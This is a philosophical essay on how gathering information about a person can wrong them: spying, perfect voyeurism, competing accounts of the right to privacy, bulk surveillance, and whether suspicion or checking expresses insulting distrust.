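# Moral Costs of Inquiry: How Gathering Information Can Wrong People, and What That Means for Duties to Investigate

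## How can finding something out wrong a person?

Inquiry is activity aimed at answering a question, such as looking, asking, searching, testing or recording. Most inquiry harms nobody, but when the question is about a person, the way someone goes about answering it can wrong that person. This problem comes up between spouses, between employers and staff, in police searches and newspaper investigations, and lately with AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks for someone by taking actions such as browsing or logging in. People often can't avoid the problem by leaving each other alone, because they also have a duty to investigate, meaning an obligation to gather more evidence before acting when they are unsure.

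Anna has begun to suspect that her partner, Ben, is seeing someone else, and they are due to sign a lease on Monday. Ben is asleep. His phone is on the kitchen table, and Anna knows the passcode from watching him type it.

If Anna opens the phone and reads Ben's messages, his plainest complaint is **intrusion**, which means observing, entering or searching what a person is entitled to keep from the inquirer. Other people have that complaint too. Ben's sister may have written to him about her health, and Anna will read that while looking for her answer. In *The Virtuous Spy*, the legal philosopher Anita Allen (2008) calls this over-collection and describes it as a common problem with spying, since gathering more than the question requires makes the search more invasive than necessary.

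Ben might mind that Anna looked through his phone even if it holds nothing he minds her seeing. His complaint would then be about **expressed suspicion**, because she has treated him as someone whose word is not good enough. He could have the same complaint if she never touched the phone but asked him where he really was on Thursday. How serious the complaint is depends a good deal on her grounds, since the question is less insulting after three unexplained absences than after none.

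Now suppose Anna wakes Ben and asks to borrow the phone to check a train time. She has lied to get an answer, and **deception** is a separate wrong. Ben could hold it against her even if he would have handed over the phone had she asked honestly. Lying is also different from keeping quiet. Spying is secret by definition, as Allen points out, but a spy need not lie.

The last possibility is **access acquisition**, gaining the ability to see or enter something, whether or not one then uses it. Anna might add her own fingerprint to Ben's phone, put it back on the table and never open it. This is the most disputable of the four candidates, because she has learned nothing. Lauritz Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, quotes a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a neighbour invents a device that sees through walls. Thomson thought that the neighbour violates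 nobody's right to privacy until he points it at a house, and Munch agrees. What Anna did seems worse in at least one respect, because she altered Ben's phone without authorization, that is, without permission from someone entitled to give it. So Ben may have a complaint about the change to his phone even if Anna has not yet violated his privacy.

Permission can prevent all of these wrongs. Allen imagines a friend who is trying to give up drugs, hands over a key to her apartment, and asks for unannounced searches of her things. Whoever uses the key has ongoing access to her home, searches private rooms and looks for signs of a lapse, but the friend has no complaint about any of it.

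### What counts as inquiry

On the definition that serves best here, a person inquires when she both holds a question open and takes steps towards answering it. By this definition, Anna has not yet inquired into anything while she stands looking at the phone.

The first condition comes from Jane Friedman, a philosopher at New York University, who argues in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that nobody inquires without an attitude towards a question, such as curiosity or wondering. She describes a detective who drives to a suspect's house and knocks on the door. Someone visiting a friend makes the same movements, and so might an actor who shadows the detective to prepare for a role. Only the detective is trying to find out who robbed the bank, and her attitude towards that question sets her apart. Friedman leaves open how much action an inquirer must also perform. Munch, who builds on her work,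 adds the second condition, that a person who wants to know something but does nothing about it is not inquiring.

The two conditions can start at different times. In *Zetetic Epistemology* (Friedman 2020), the narrator wonders on a walk why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", drops the matter, and looks it up a week later when she wins a boat and has to name it. She opened the question on the walk and began to investigate it at her computer. Anna may likewise have had her question in mind for weeks before she picks up the phone.

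Other philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere. Smith (2020), in *Simply Finding Answers*, defines inquiry as the activity that aims at answering a question, without reference to the inquirer's attitudes. A different Friedman (2024), writing in *Mind*, describes an account on which holding the question open is enough. This last account is awkward for the ethics of inquiry because it would make Anna an inquirer into Ben's life during all the weeks when she did nothing to him.

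The definition also leaves out some wrongful snooping. Jane Friedman imagines the fictional detective Inspector Morse investigating a murder he committed himself. He interviews witnesses and takes notes as usual, but because he already knows the answer, on her account he isn't inquiring. His questions may still embarrass the witnesses. Someone who goes through an ex-partner's phone purely to frighten him isn't inquiring either, but plainly wrongs him.

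### Which questions to ask

Philosophers of inquiry have mostly asked when and how it is rational to inquire. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, centres her discussion on the principle that if one wants to figure out the answer to a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. Her inquirer wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she ought to stand outside and count, ignoring the other things she could be learning on the street. By the same principle, Anna ought to read the messages if nothing else would settle her question before Monday. Friedman allows that the principle may not settle what one should do all things considered. If someone phones the counter to report an accident at the window factory, for example, perhaps she should leave. Ben's claim to keep his messages to himself also comes from outside the inquiry, and a theory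 of efficient inquiry does not take it into account.

The case for a duty to investigate starts from how much depends on what people believe when they act. Anna is about to commit herself and her money based on a belief about Ben. A doctor who prescribes without asking about allergies risks much more, and the patient bears the risk. Genae Matthews reports in *Fit-Related Reasons to Inquire* that the moral philosopher Holly Smith has argued that any theory which bases a person's obligations on her beliefs about her options must also require her to gather information before she acts. One might add that people could otherwise reduce their obligations by deliberately avoiding information.

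Matthews asks which questions people ought to take up in the first place, an issue she thinks philosophers have neglected. In one of her cases, a schoolgirl named Emily always asks her best friend Ursula about her classes and favourite bands. Ursula never asks anything back, and Emily comes to resent it. Matthews thinks the resentment is fair, because friends share in each other's successes and troubles and defend each other's reputations, and they can do neither without knowing what the other cares about. She says Ursula can't always make up for it by listening closely whenever Emily volunteers something, because what Ursula knows would then depend on what Emily happens to mention.

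Matthews argues that when morality requires us to know something, the requirement itself makes the question worth asking. This is stronger than the claim that it would be nice of Ursula to ask. By contrast, the fact that my admiration would please my brother may be a moral reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. If Matthews is right, people can fail one another by inquiring too little, and "mind your own business" is not a safe rule.

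Her argument supports asking questions, however, and gives little support to other methods of finding out. Ursula has a duty to ask Emily. Matthews draws on Daniela Dover, who holds that taking someone seriously in conversation includes seeking her own view of her character. Reading Emily's diary would fill the same gaps in Ursula's knowledge but would exclude Emily from the process. Whether a question is appropriate also depends on who asks it. Laura Hernández (2025), in *The Epistemology of Privacy*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives the example of a colleague who regularly asks very inappropriate questions about one's personal life. Some of those questions might be just what a close friend should ask.

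### Spying, open surveillance and prying

Allen distinguishes three ways of finding out about people by what the target knows and what the inquirer does. Spying is monitoring or investigating someone secretly. It requires no special equipment or hired agent, so Anna spies if she reads the messages while Ben sleeps. Open surveillance is unwanted observation of people who know they are being observed. Anna would be doing this if she insisted that Ben share his phone's location with her from now on. Prying is also open, but it works by "meddlesome questions", as when Anna asks Ben what he thinks of each of his colleagues, by name.

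Any of these may interfere with what people expect to keep private. Spying is also objectionable because it is secret. Allen compares it to cheating, because the target still trusts social rules that the spy has stopped following. This is part of why she presumes that spying on other adults is wrong.

Secrecy takes away Ben's chance to refuse, or to explain that the Thursday absences were visits to a debt adviser. But it also spares him the insult of the question, at least until he finds out. If Anna asks him openly, she gives him the chance to answer but also shows him her suspicion. Allen thinks that even an unfaithful partner deserves a polite confrontation before any spying, or instead of it. Asking seems right as a first step, but it works well only when the person has no strong reason to lie, and someone having an affair does.

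### Wronging, harming and outweighing

To wrong someone is to violate a claim that person has, while to harm someone is to make them worse off. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If Anna reads Ben's messages, finds nothing and signs the lease in better spirits, Ben may be no worse off, or even better off, but she has still violated his claim that she not read them. If she instead asks him a fair question, hears an honest answer and leaves him, she has harmed him badly without wronging him.

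Suppose the target in Hernández's example is resilient and never answers the colleague's questions. The colleague has learned nothing, and the target has perhaps lost only some patience. Hernández still regards the questions as a violation of the right to privacy. Someone who thinks that only harm matters would have to call the colleague's conduct merely risky or annoying, which seems too weak a description of a campaign of intimate questions at work.

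An inquiry can wrong someone in this way and still be the right thing to do. A pro tanto wrong counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. An act is wrong overall when the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. Suppose Ben, who has been depressed, went missing this morning and left his phone behind. Reading his messages would still intrude on him, but Anna should read them.

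The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose theory Hernández defends, distinguishes between infringing a right to privacy and violating it. Suppose the police learn that someone's diary contains information that would save a thousand lives, and they read it. On Véliz's usage, they justifiably infringe the owner's right to privacy, and "violate" is reserved for cases without sufficient justification. This use of "violate" is narrower than the one in the definition of wronging above, but the substance is the same, because the owner still has a claim even when it is outweighed.

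Because the claim survives, the police have reason to read only as much of the diary as they need and to explain themselves afterwards. If it vanished, they could post copies of the diary in the station. Allen similarly allows that spying is sometimes permissible, even mandatory, but insists that a good reason to spy does not justify every method of doing it.

### From acquiring to disclosing

Someone can wrong a person by acquiring information about them, storing it, using it or disclosing it to others. If Anna reads Ben's messages, photographs a few of them, brings them up in an argument and sends the photographs to her mother, Ben can object to each step for a different reason. US law on foreign intelligence makes a similar distinction. As Allen explains, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 obliges the government to minimise the collection, retention and dissemination of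 information about Americans, so even when a wiretap is lawful, there are limits on what officials may keep or pass on.

Sometimes the wrong lies entirely in what a person does with information after learning it. Hernández describes a man who learns of a friend's medical diagnosis because the friend chooses to tell him, and who then sells the news to the friend's health insurer. Véliz counts this as an invasion of the friend's privacy because the man makes the friend lose privacy to the insurer. Hernández replies that the man did not invade the friend's privacy, since he already had the information by consent, and that his wrong was to misuse it. Hernández's argument seems stronger to me.

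The moral costs of inquiry, in the strict sense, come from acquiring information rather than using it. Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd whose ring makes him invisible, illustrates the difference. In Allen's retelling, Gyges at first spies on his fellow shepherds for amusement, and only later uses what he learns to win a post at court, seduce the queen and kill the king. The later crimes are so much worse that a reader can forget the spying, but the other shepherds had a complaint before Gyges did anything with what he heard.

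Acquisition does not always involve learning, either. Anna could copy every message to her laptop overnight and never open the file, in which case she would have acquired and stored Ben's correspondence without knowing any of what it said. Munch would say that she began an inquiry and left it incomplete, which fits his broader view that all violations of the right to privacy are instances of inquiry.

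## Does spying wrong someone who never finds out?

The claim that Anna wrongs Ben by reading his messages, even if he ends up no worse off, is hardest to defend if he never finds out. At least one philosopher thinks the claim is false in that case.

In *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, Tony Doyle (2009) argues that there is nothing wrong with perfect voyeurism, which he defines as covert watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicises. He thinks voyeurism that is discovered or publicised can do grave harm, and that the law should punish it severely to the extent that it does. If he is right, the moral cost of a secret inquiry depends entirely on how likely it is to come out and what would follow if it did.

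Doyle's view permits less spying than it seems to, because nobody who starts spying can know that it will stay secret. Ben might wake up while Anna is reading, or she might let something slip a year later. So even on Doyle's view, Anna puts Ben at risk when she picks up the phone. But he denies that Ben still has a complaint if he never finds out.

### Harm that nobody notices

Gerald Foos owned a motel near Denver and reportedly spent several decades secretly watching his guests. He told the writer Gay Talese that this was harmless because the guests were unaware of it. Boonin (2017), a philosopher who discussed the case after Talese's book *The Voyeur's Motel* came out, thinks that Foos was relying on the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you, and that the adage is mistaken about harm. (By talking to Talese, Foos also stopped being a perfect voyeur.)

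A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, distinguishes between harming a person by frustrating an important desire of hers and harming her by making her believe it has been frustrated. This distinction offers one way to argue that spying can harm people who never find out. Foos's guests presumably wanted no stranger to watch them undress, and he frustrated that desire whatever they believed. The argument is weakest in assuming that a frustrated desire makes a person's life worse, since it would be odd if a football fan's life got worse every time a team he supports on another continent lost. A defender can restrict the claim to desires about one's own life, which include the guests' desire. But anyone who thinks a harm must make some difference to how a life feels or turns out will remain unconvinced.

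Solomon (2010) suggests a different harm. A reader had told her about overhearing a man say that he lost his apartment for peeping at his roommate in the shower. Solomon thinks the man is probably damaging whatever relationship he has with his roommate, even if she never finds out. This fits Anna and Ben, because Ben wrongly believes he lives with someone who would ask before searching his things. It doesn't apply to Foos's guests, who had no real relationship with him.

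Lowry Pressly makes the most ambitious proposal, in an essay for *The Point*. He imagines a bored hacker on the other side of the world who sees your every keystroke and does nothing with what she learns. Pressly thinks she still harms you, because who you are depends partly on how other people see you. Suppose you secretly enjoy graffiti. As long as nobody knows, you can still become someone who, in other people's eyes, never cared about it, but you lose that possibility with the hacker once she finds out. Pressly is unsure whether the harm ends when the hacker forgets or dies.

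On Pressly's account, being known is itself the harm, so a neighbour who learns of the graffiti by accident does the same harm as the hacker, and so does a friend you decide to tell. Pressly sees this difficulty and suggests at the end that permission may be part of what it is to be known well. That seems right, but it shifts the explanation from harm back towards what the hacker was entitled to do.

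An act can wrong someone without harming them, so spying may wrong people even when it does them no harm. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, describe a woman who has hurt a man's feelings, dreads apologizing, and rehearses the apology with a friend. The man eavesdrops out of spite, hoping for gossip, and later tells her he heard it all. She is relieved, since she no longer has to say it to his face. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt still think he clearly violated her right to privacy.

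### Three arguments that Doyle rejects

Doyle argues that Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor all fail to show that perfect voyeurism is wrong.

Benn argued in a 1971 essay that secret watchers deceive people about their own situation. A guest who undresses in a motel room chooses to do so believing that she is alone. Foos made that belief false and hid this from her, so she was making choices under conditions he had altered for reasons she would never have accepted. It matters that he was responsible for her mistake, even if an opponent replies that people are often wrong about their surroundings and that this mistake did her no harm. If the clock in her room has stopped, she has no complaint against anyone for being wrong about the time. But she does have a complaint if the owner set it back so that she would stay and pay for another night, even if she already planned to stay.

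This defence works better for Foos than for a passer-by who notices a gap in a curtain and stops to look, since the passer-by has arranged nothing. Draeger (2011), in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong*, finds voyeurism troubling even without harm or deceit, and looks instead to the complex social conventions through which people show each other disrespect. On that view, the passer-by treats the woman inside as something to look at, in a society where everyone knows to turn away. The wrong would then depend partly on local custom, which is plausible for nudity but less so for reading someone's letters.

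Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, lists Nathan among the philosophers who understand privacy as control and Moor among those who understand it as a limit on other people's access. On Nathan's view, the guest can complain that she no longer decides who sees her. Moor and Herman Tavani wrote that privacy is fundamentally protection from intrusion and from information gathering by others. Foos's guests lost that protection even though they did not know it.

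Doyle could accept all this and still ask why the loss matters if it has no further consequences. Nathan and Moor's best reply is to point to other moral claims that can be violated without consequences. Pressly mentions someone who steals a television and returns it after the Super Bowl. If the owner was away that week and never learns of it, the thief still wronged him. Doyle must either reject that verdict too or explain how taking differs from looking. He must also explain what he calls the stubborn intuition that perfect voyeurism is wrong. A sympathiser might say that people learn to condemn voyeurs from ordinary cases, where someone may well find out, and carry that judgement over to artificial cases where nobody can. This has some force, but it would equally discredit the belief that a perfectly concealed affair wrongs the deceived partner, which few people will want to give up.

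### Looking, knowing and the power to look

On Thomson's account in *The Right to Privacy* (1975), whether spying violates someone's right to privacy does not depend on whether they find out. People violate the right by doing certain things, such as looking and listening, and nobody violates it simply by knowing something. Suppose Anna and Ben quarrel with the windows open and a neighbour hears every word from the street. She knows about the quarrel but has done nothing to them. If they quarrel quietly and she presses a listening device to the wall, she violates their right, though she may learn exactly the same things. Munch supports Thomson's view by arguing that knowing is a state rather than something a person does, and states are not natural candidates for violating rights.

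Thomson also thinks that merely having the power to look violates nothing, which she illustrates with a neighbour who has an X-ray device. For her, the violation is the looking itself, not the knowledge gained from it. In a case from the philosopher Adam Moore, retold by Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, someone with no short-term memory looks into your safe with an X-ray device and immediately forgets what he saw. Moore thinks he has still crossed a boundary that he had no right to cross.

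According to Pomona College's teaching notes on Thomson's article, she holds that the right to privacy is a loose name for parts of other rights, mainly those over property and one's own person, rather than a separate right. If you own a watch, you have a claim that others not take it without permission, and she thinks you also have a claim that they not look at it. You waive the claim against looking when you wear the watch in the street and keep it when you leave the watch at home. Rickless (2007), in *The right to privacy unveiled*, calls this position reductionism and reports that most writers on the subject reject it but disagree about what should replace it.

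Thomson's theory easily explains how Anna wrongs Ben, because the phone belongs to him. Foos is a harder case, because he owned the rooms he was looking into. To explain how he wronged his guests, Thomson has to say that their rights over their own persons include a right not to be looked at. Everyone would then waive that right by going out in public, though few people think of going out as waiving a right.

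Andrei Marmor instead derives the right to privacy from people's interest in controlling how they present themselves to others. A woman in the street has dressed for the street and is presenting herself to anyone who passes, so passers-by can look at her without her having waived any right. In the motel room she is presenting herself only to her husband, or to nobody, and Foos takes that choice away by watching her. This account better explains why anyone should care about being looked at. It also allows that Foos wrongs her even if she never finds out, because she can lose control over who sees what without noticing.

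But self-presentation can also suffer when nobody sees anything. Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, points out that a dummy camera can change the behavior of someone who doesn't know it is a dummy. If the right to privacy protects self-presentation, whoever put up the camera seems to have infringed that right. Lundgren thinks this confuses a right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is safe. The case is in a sense the reverse of perfect voyeurism, because the person is affected without being watched.

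### Messages that nobody read

The disagreement over control became political in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ were collecting internet and phone data in bulk. The agencies stored the data for analysts to search, but nobody ever read most of it. Tim Berners-Lee and Senator Rand Paul called this a breach of privacy, and the NSA's director replied that the programmes protected privacy. The puzzle here is whether the agencies did anything to a person whose messages nobody opened, which is a separate question from whether they had enough suspicion or the right warrants to justify a search.

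Macnish suggests that the two sides disagreed because they had different definitions of privacy in mind. On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone learns or perceives something about them. On the control account, they lose it as soon as they no longer control who can learn things about them. The agencies invaded the privacy of whole populations if the control account is correct, but only that of the people whose messages an analyst read if the access account is correct.

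Macnish defends the access account with a story about a diary. He leaves it in a coffee shop, comes back half an hour later, and finds it on a stranger's table. She hands it over and explains that she kept it shut and made sure no one else opened it. He had no control over the diary for thirty minutes, but it seems wrong to say his privacy suffered.

In another version, the diary's owner is a public figure, and the stranger was on the phone the whole time and never opened the diary. She sees the panic on his face, pretends to have read it and demands £100,000. He has lost no privacy here either, yet he is much worse off than if she had read every page out of curiosity and kept quiet. Macnish concludes that losing control of information can be a serious harm without being a loss of privacy, and that it may be worse than losing privacy.

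Macnish also argues that losing control of his diary puts him at risk. While he has it, he decides what happens to it and takes both the gains and the losses. Once someone else has it, she decides, and she could keep the money from selling it while he suffers the losses. A state that holds people's correspondence is in a similar position. Citizens who can't tell whether anyone has read their messages may act as though someone has, for example by staying away from a lawful demonstration. Macnish thinks critics of the NSA do better to press these points than to argue about privacy, since the agencies can answer a privacy complaint by saying that they read messages only in specific, justified cases.

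The diary is only a loose model of bulk collection, because the stranger happened to find it, while the agencies went looking. Macnish acknowledges this and considers a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window. The couple suspect him and turn up their music, so he hears nothing. Macnish says the spy has done wrong by trying but has not violated the privacy of their conversation. Macnish leaves open whether a program that scans messages for key words counts as accessing them. If it does, the agencies invaded privacy on a vast scale even by his own definition.

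Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree that the stranger in the coffee shop doesn't violate the owner's right to privacy, but they think this is because the owner forgot the diary himself. If the wind blows a diary out of your bag and a pedestrian can't help reading a line as he picks it up, he gains access to it without violating your right to privacy. They think a violation depends on whether another person is responsible for the loss of control. In their own example, Smith taps his neighbour Jones's telephone with a device that doesn't interfere with Jones's property. Jones is away for months and never uses the phone, so Smith hears nothing. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt find it clear that Smith still violates Jones's right to privacy.

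Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also want to show that the neighbour in Thomson's X-ray example does not violate the right to privacy. They distinguish two kinds of control over information. You have republican control when nobody else is able to get at the information, and negative control when you can stop anyone who actually tries. A neighbour who builds the X-ray device but leaves it on a shelf deprives you only of republican control. Smith, however, has tried to listen, so Jones has lost negative control, and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think only that loss violates the right.

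They also say that the NSA violates people's rights by storing data even if no employee ever looks at it. This is harder to reconcile with their distinction, because an agency that holds a billion messages it has no plan to open seems rather like the neighbour with the device on the shelf. To reach their verdict, they have to count collecting the messages as an attempt to access them. That may be reasonable, but then the verdict depends on what counts as an attempt and has little to do with control.

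### Munch's three cases

Munch starts from a strict form of the access account, on which you have privacy about a fact as long as other people don't know it. He wants to keep this definition and still explain how the NSA could violate people's rights by collecting information that nobody read. He therefore uses three cases to argue that someone can violate the right to privacy without reducing anyone's privacy.

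In the first case, Barrack secretly installs a camera in Dough's house and never looks at the footage. Dough keeps his privacy in the strict sense, since nobody has learned anything, but Munch thinks that Barrack plainly violates his right to it. Because this reaction might really be to the trespass, the tapped phone is a better test. Nobody enters anything that belongs to Jones, and the reaction is much the same, if a little weaker.

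Macnish would say that Barrack, like the NSA, may have done a serious wrong but didn't violate privacy. Lundgren shows that an access theorist could avoid this conclusion by holding that the right to privacy includes a right not to have others expose your private affairs to substantial risk. In his example, a hacker breaks the security on a cloud store of very personal files, so that anyone could read them, though nobody does. The hacker seems to infringe the owner's privacy, and risk explains this without any appeal to control. Risk would also explain why Barrack seems to infringe privacy, since anyone who finds the recording can watch it. Lundgren says he is only showing how access theorists could accommodate the intuition about the hacker, not defending it.

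Véliz reaches the same verdict for a different reason. She thinks the right protects robust privacy, which you can lack even when nobody is looking. Someone violates the right by putting himself in a position to invade your privacy while intending to do so now, later, or if circumstances change. Barrack has done this, because only his own choice keeps him from watching the footage. Munch gives a simpler explanation, that Barrack has begun an inquiry and left it incomplete, as Anna would if she copied Ben's messages and never opened the file.

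Munch's second case is Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about Linda. Nobody can know something false, so on the strict access account Linda's privacy is intact. The case is slightly implausible, since Shoshana must at least have learned that Linda keeps a diary, but it is still a problem for Lundgren. If Shoshana reasons badly enough, the risk that she learns anything is close to zero, yet she seems to violate Linda's right as much as a cleverer reader would. Véliz can say that Shoshana has excellent evidence and could easily get it right next time. Munch counts Shoshana's reading as an inquiry even though it fails.

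Suppose Anna opens a letter from a clinic telling Ben that he has a serious illness, but the laboratory had mixed up the samples. She now has good reasons to believe something false about his health. If a person loses privacy only when others learn truths about him, Ben has lost none with respect to the illness, though Anna has learned that he took a test. It would follow that someone who copied a clinic's entire records invaded the medical privacy only of the patients whose diagnoses were correct, which seems arbitrary.

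Defamation doesn't cover the case, because Anna has told nobody. Calling it an attempted invasion of privacy fits her state of mind, but leaves out that Ben would be just as exposed to her pity, or to her leaving, as if the result had been right. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement of truth and say that a justified false belief can also reduce a person's privacy. Munch mentions Pierre Le Morvan's version of this view but sets it aside because it doesn't cover Dough, about whom Barrack has no beliefs. Munch's own account has the advantage of covering the clinic letter without adjustment, because opening it was a step towards answering a question about Ben.

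The third case is Sophia, who buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never uses it. Munch agrees with Thomson that Miranda has no complaint yet. He argues that Véliz must disagree, because Sophia has put herself in a position to spy, intending to do so. His own account is meant to distinguish Sophia, who only acquired the means to gather evidence, from Barrack, who was already gathering it.

This line is less clear than Munch makes it sound. He says that an inquiry can last a long time and include many smaller activities that serve the goal of answering a question, such as going to the library to search for books. If that trip is part of the inquiry, it is hard to see why a trip to the shop that sells X-ray devices isn't. He can answer that only gathering evidence counts, but a camera just installed in an empty house hasn't gathered any either. Anna's fingerprint on Ben's phone raises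 the same problem, as does an AI agent that obtains access and never uses it. Munch also concedes that his objection to Véliz may look question-begging, since it assumes that Thomson was right about the neighbour.

### Looking without a question

Marmor supplies a counterexample to Munch's view that every violation of the right to privacy is an instance of inquiry. Bob is playing with his new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. He isn't trying to find anything out. Marmor is inclined to say that Bob inadvertently violates Mary's right to privacy.

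Munch accepts this and amends his view. He draws a comparison with criminal law, which treats intentional and negligent killing as two forms of the same kind of wrong. Violating privacy, he says, likewise has intentional and careless forms, and in both the person takes steps that could form part of an inquiry. Bob took such steps, because someone who wanted to know what Mary was doing would do exactly what he did.

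The amendment gives the right verdict on Bob but has a serious drawback, because almost any use of one's eyes could form part of an inquiry, including a glance at a lit window from the top deck of a bus. Munch can accept this, since he offers only a necessary condition and leaves it to other moral considerations to determine which of these acts violate anyone's right. But the account then explains rather little. On this view, people violate privacy by doing the kinds of things through which people find things out, which is close to what Thomson had already said.

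Bob's case is also less unusual than it looks, because a voyeur may watch for pleasure, with no question he wants answered. Foos may have done this on many nights. If so, the original inquiry account leaves out a familiar kind of spying, and Munch needs the amendment to cover voyeurs as well as careless owners of X-ray machines. Lundgren's version of the access account avoids this problem because accessing a person's private affairs is enough, whatever the motive.

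### Where the accounts part

The table shows each account's verdict on four cases, as implied by its definitions or its author's discussion. The verdicts concern only the right to privacy, so an act marked "no" may still wrong the person in another way.

| Does it violate the right to privacy? | Strict access account | Negative control (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt) | Risk (Lundgren) | Robust privacy (Véliz) | Inquiry (Munch) |
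|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna reads Ben's messages and he never finds out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barrack never views the footage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shoshana forms only false beliefs | No | Yes | Only if the risk was substantial | Yes | Yes |
| Sophia never uses the device | No | No | Only if the risk was substantial | Yes | No |

None of the accounts makes the answer depend on whether the victim finds out, so Doyle disagrees with all of them. If he is wrong about perfect voyeurism, Anna wronged Ben on the night she read his messages, however well the lease works out. His best remaining argument is that a right is not worth having if others can violate it without affecting its holder. The example of the returned television is a fair answer to that argument, though it does not prove him wrong.

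The positions in the other rows have much weaker support. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt appeal to their intuition about the tapped phone, Macnish appeals to his about the diary, and Munch assumes Thomson's verdict on the X-ray device. They each then propose a definition that implies the verdict they started with. Readers who don't share the starting intuition get little independent reason to adopt it.

For most practical purposes, this disagreement matters less than the length of the debate suggests. Macnish thinks that the NSA violated nobody's privacy by storing unread messages, but that storing them may have harmed people more than a privacy violation would have. Someone who accepts his view and someone who accepts Munch's could agree that the agency owed the public a justification. They would disagree about an archive that nobody outside the agency knew about, that was never at real risk of leaking,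 and that the agency deleted unopened. Macnish objects to fear and risk, and such an archive would cause no fear and carry hardly any risk. Munch would still say that the agency had wrongfully inquired into the lives of everyone in it.

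## Can checking up on someone wrong them by showing distrust?

Suppose Ben told Anna months ago that she could read anything on his phone. If she opens it now, in front of him, she neither intrudes nor spies, but he may still be hurt. He may mind that she thinks he is seeing someone else, or that she would rather check than take his word. Or he may mind how the checking changes their relationship, since they used to trust each other without looking. People use "distrust" for all three complaints, but each needs its own argument.

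### Thinking badly of someone

Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, defends **doxastic wronging**, the view that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In her example, from the television series *Grace and Frankie*, Grace reveals in an interview that she thinks one of her daughters has ruined the family company and that the other is not the smart one. She is willing to apologise for saying so, but her daughter Mallory replies that the trouble is that Grace believed it. For Basu, Grace's beliefs wronged her daughters in particular, whether or not she ever acted on them.

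Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describe a difficulty for this view. Beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence, and whether a belief would insult Ben has no bearing on whether it is true, so the insult looks like the wrong kind of reason for Anna to give the belief up. But if the belief is wrong to hold only because the evidence doesn't support it, then it already fails ordinary standards of evidence, and morality adds no further objection.

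Marušić and White's solution draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted taking part in a relationship with someone and regarding him as a thing to be managed or predicted. Suppose a partner who regrets betraying you promises never to do it again. You could believe him, distrust him, or work out from his character and circumstances that there is a 60 percent chance he will keep the promise. The estimate may be accurate, but in making it you would be treating his promise as one more piece of data about him. Marušić and White think we wrong people when our beliefs fall short of the regard they can legitimately expect, and that friends and loved ones normally expect trust.

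They don't say that every failure to believe someone wrongs that person. They rely on the epistemologist Tyler Burge, who holds that we are entitled to accept what people tell us unless we have special reasons for doubt. Three unexplained absences look like special reasons, so this account protects Ben well against groundless suspicion but much less well against Anna's.

It also matters that Anna only suspects. Basu says that if Grace had merely doubted or feared those things about her daughters, they would seem to have no complaint. By that standard, Anna doesn't wrong Ben while she is still wondering. Most people who check are in the same position, since they check because they haven't made up their minds. Marušić and White think that withholding judgement can also wrong someone. This fits Ben's reaction better, because he told Anna where he was and she hasn't decided whether to believe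 him.

*Do Your Homework!*, a paper in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, rejects doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, and puts the fault in the inquiry. It discusses a case from Basu and Mark Schroeder in which a man who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where a guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His partner smells it, and he can tell from her face that she thinks he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder say that her belief wrongs him even though the evidence supports it. *Do Your Homework!* replies that she reached it too fast. It proposes that people have a right to a certain degree of inquiry. When a belief would damage someone's interests, such as their reputation or a relationship, others owe it to them to investigate further before settling on it.

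If that is correct, suspicion can give Maria a duty to check more, though Mark might not welcome this. Smelling his breath or phoning the organisers would be more thorough than glancing at his sleeve, but also more humiliating. As with Anna and Ben, it seems better to ask him first.

The two views differ when Maria investigates properly and still gets it wrong. *Do Your Homework!* implies that Mark then has no complaint. Basu accepts moral encroachment, the view that high moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, but she denies that meeting the higher standard always clears the believer. She compares such a believer to scientists who test a drug as carefully as anyone could and then see it kill people. The comparison is not very persuasive here, because the dead patients suffered a terrible harm that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. If Maria asked, listened and checked,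 but a freak coincidence misled her, it seems more natural to say that Mark was unlucky than that she wronged him.

### The insult in being checked

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that not being believed is an insult and may be an injury. In *Insult and Injustice in Epistemic Partiality*, Warman (2023) builds on Allen Hazlett and Finlay Malcolm. He holds that you insult a speaker by refusing to accept what she tells you if your refusal expresses unreasonable doubts about her honesty or competence. A tourist who asks the way to his hotel and then ignores your directions because he assumes you don't know your own town insults your competence. But if you refuse a speaker's word because you have better evidence or because she has deceived you before, Warman thinks you need not be insulting her. According to Warman, Malcolm agrees that it matters whether the doubts are reasonable, while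 Hazlett does not.

Warman also distinguishes being insulted from feeling insulted. Someone can insult you without your noticing, for example by mocking you in a language you don't understand. Ben, on the other hand, may feel insulted when Anna asks him a fair question about Thursday, even though her asking isn't insulting.

People often check what they already believe, so checking up on someone need not show distrust. Pilots, for example, read checklists aloud to colleagues they trust with their lives. Whether a check expresses doubt about someone depends largely on who else would have faced the same check.

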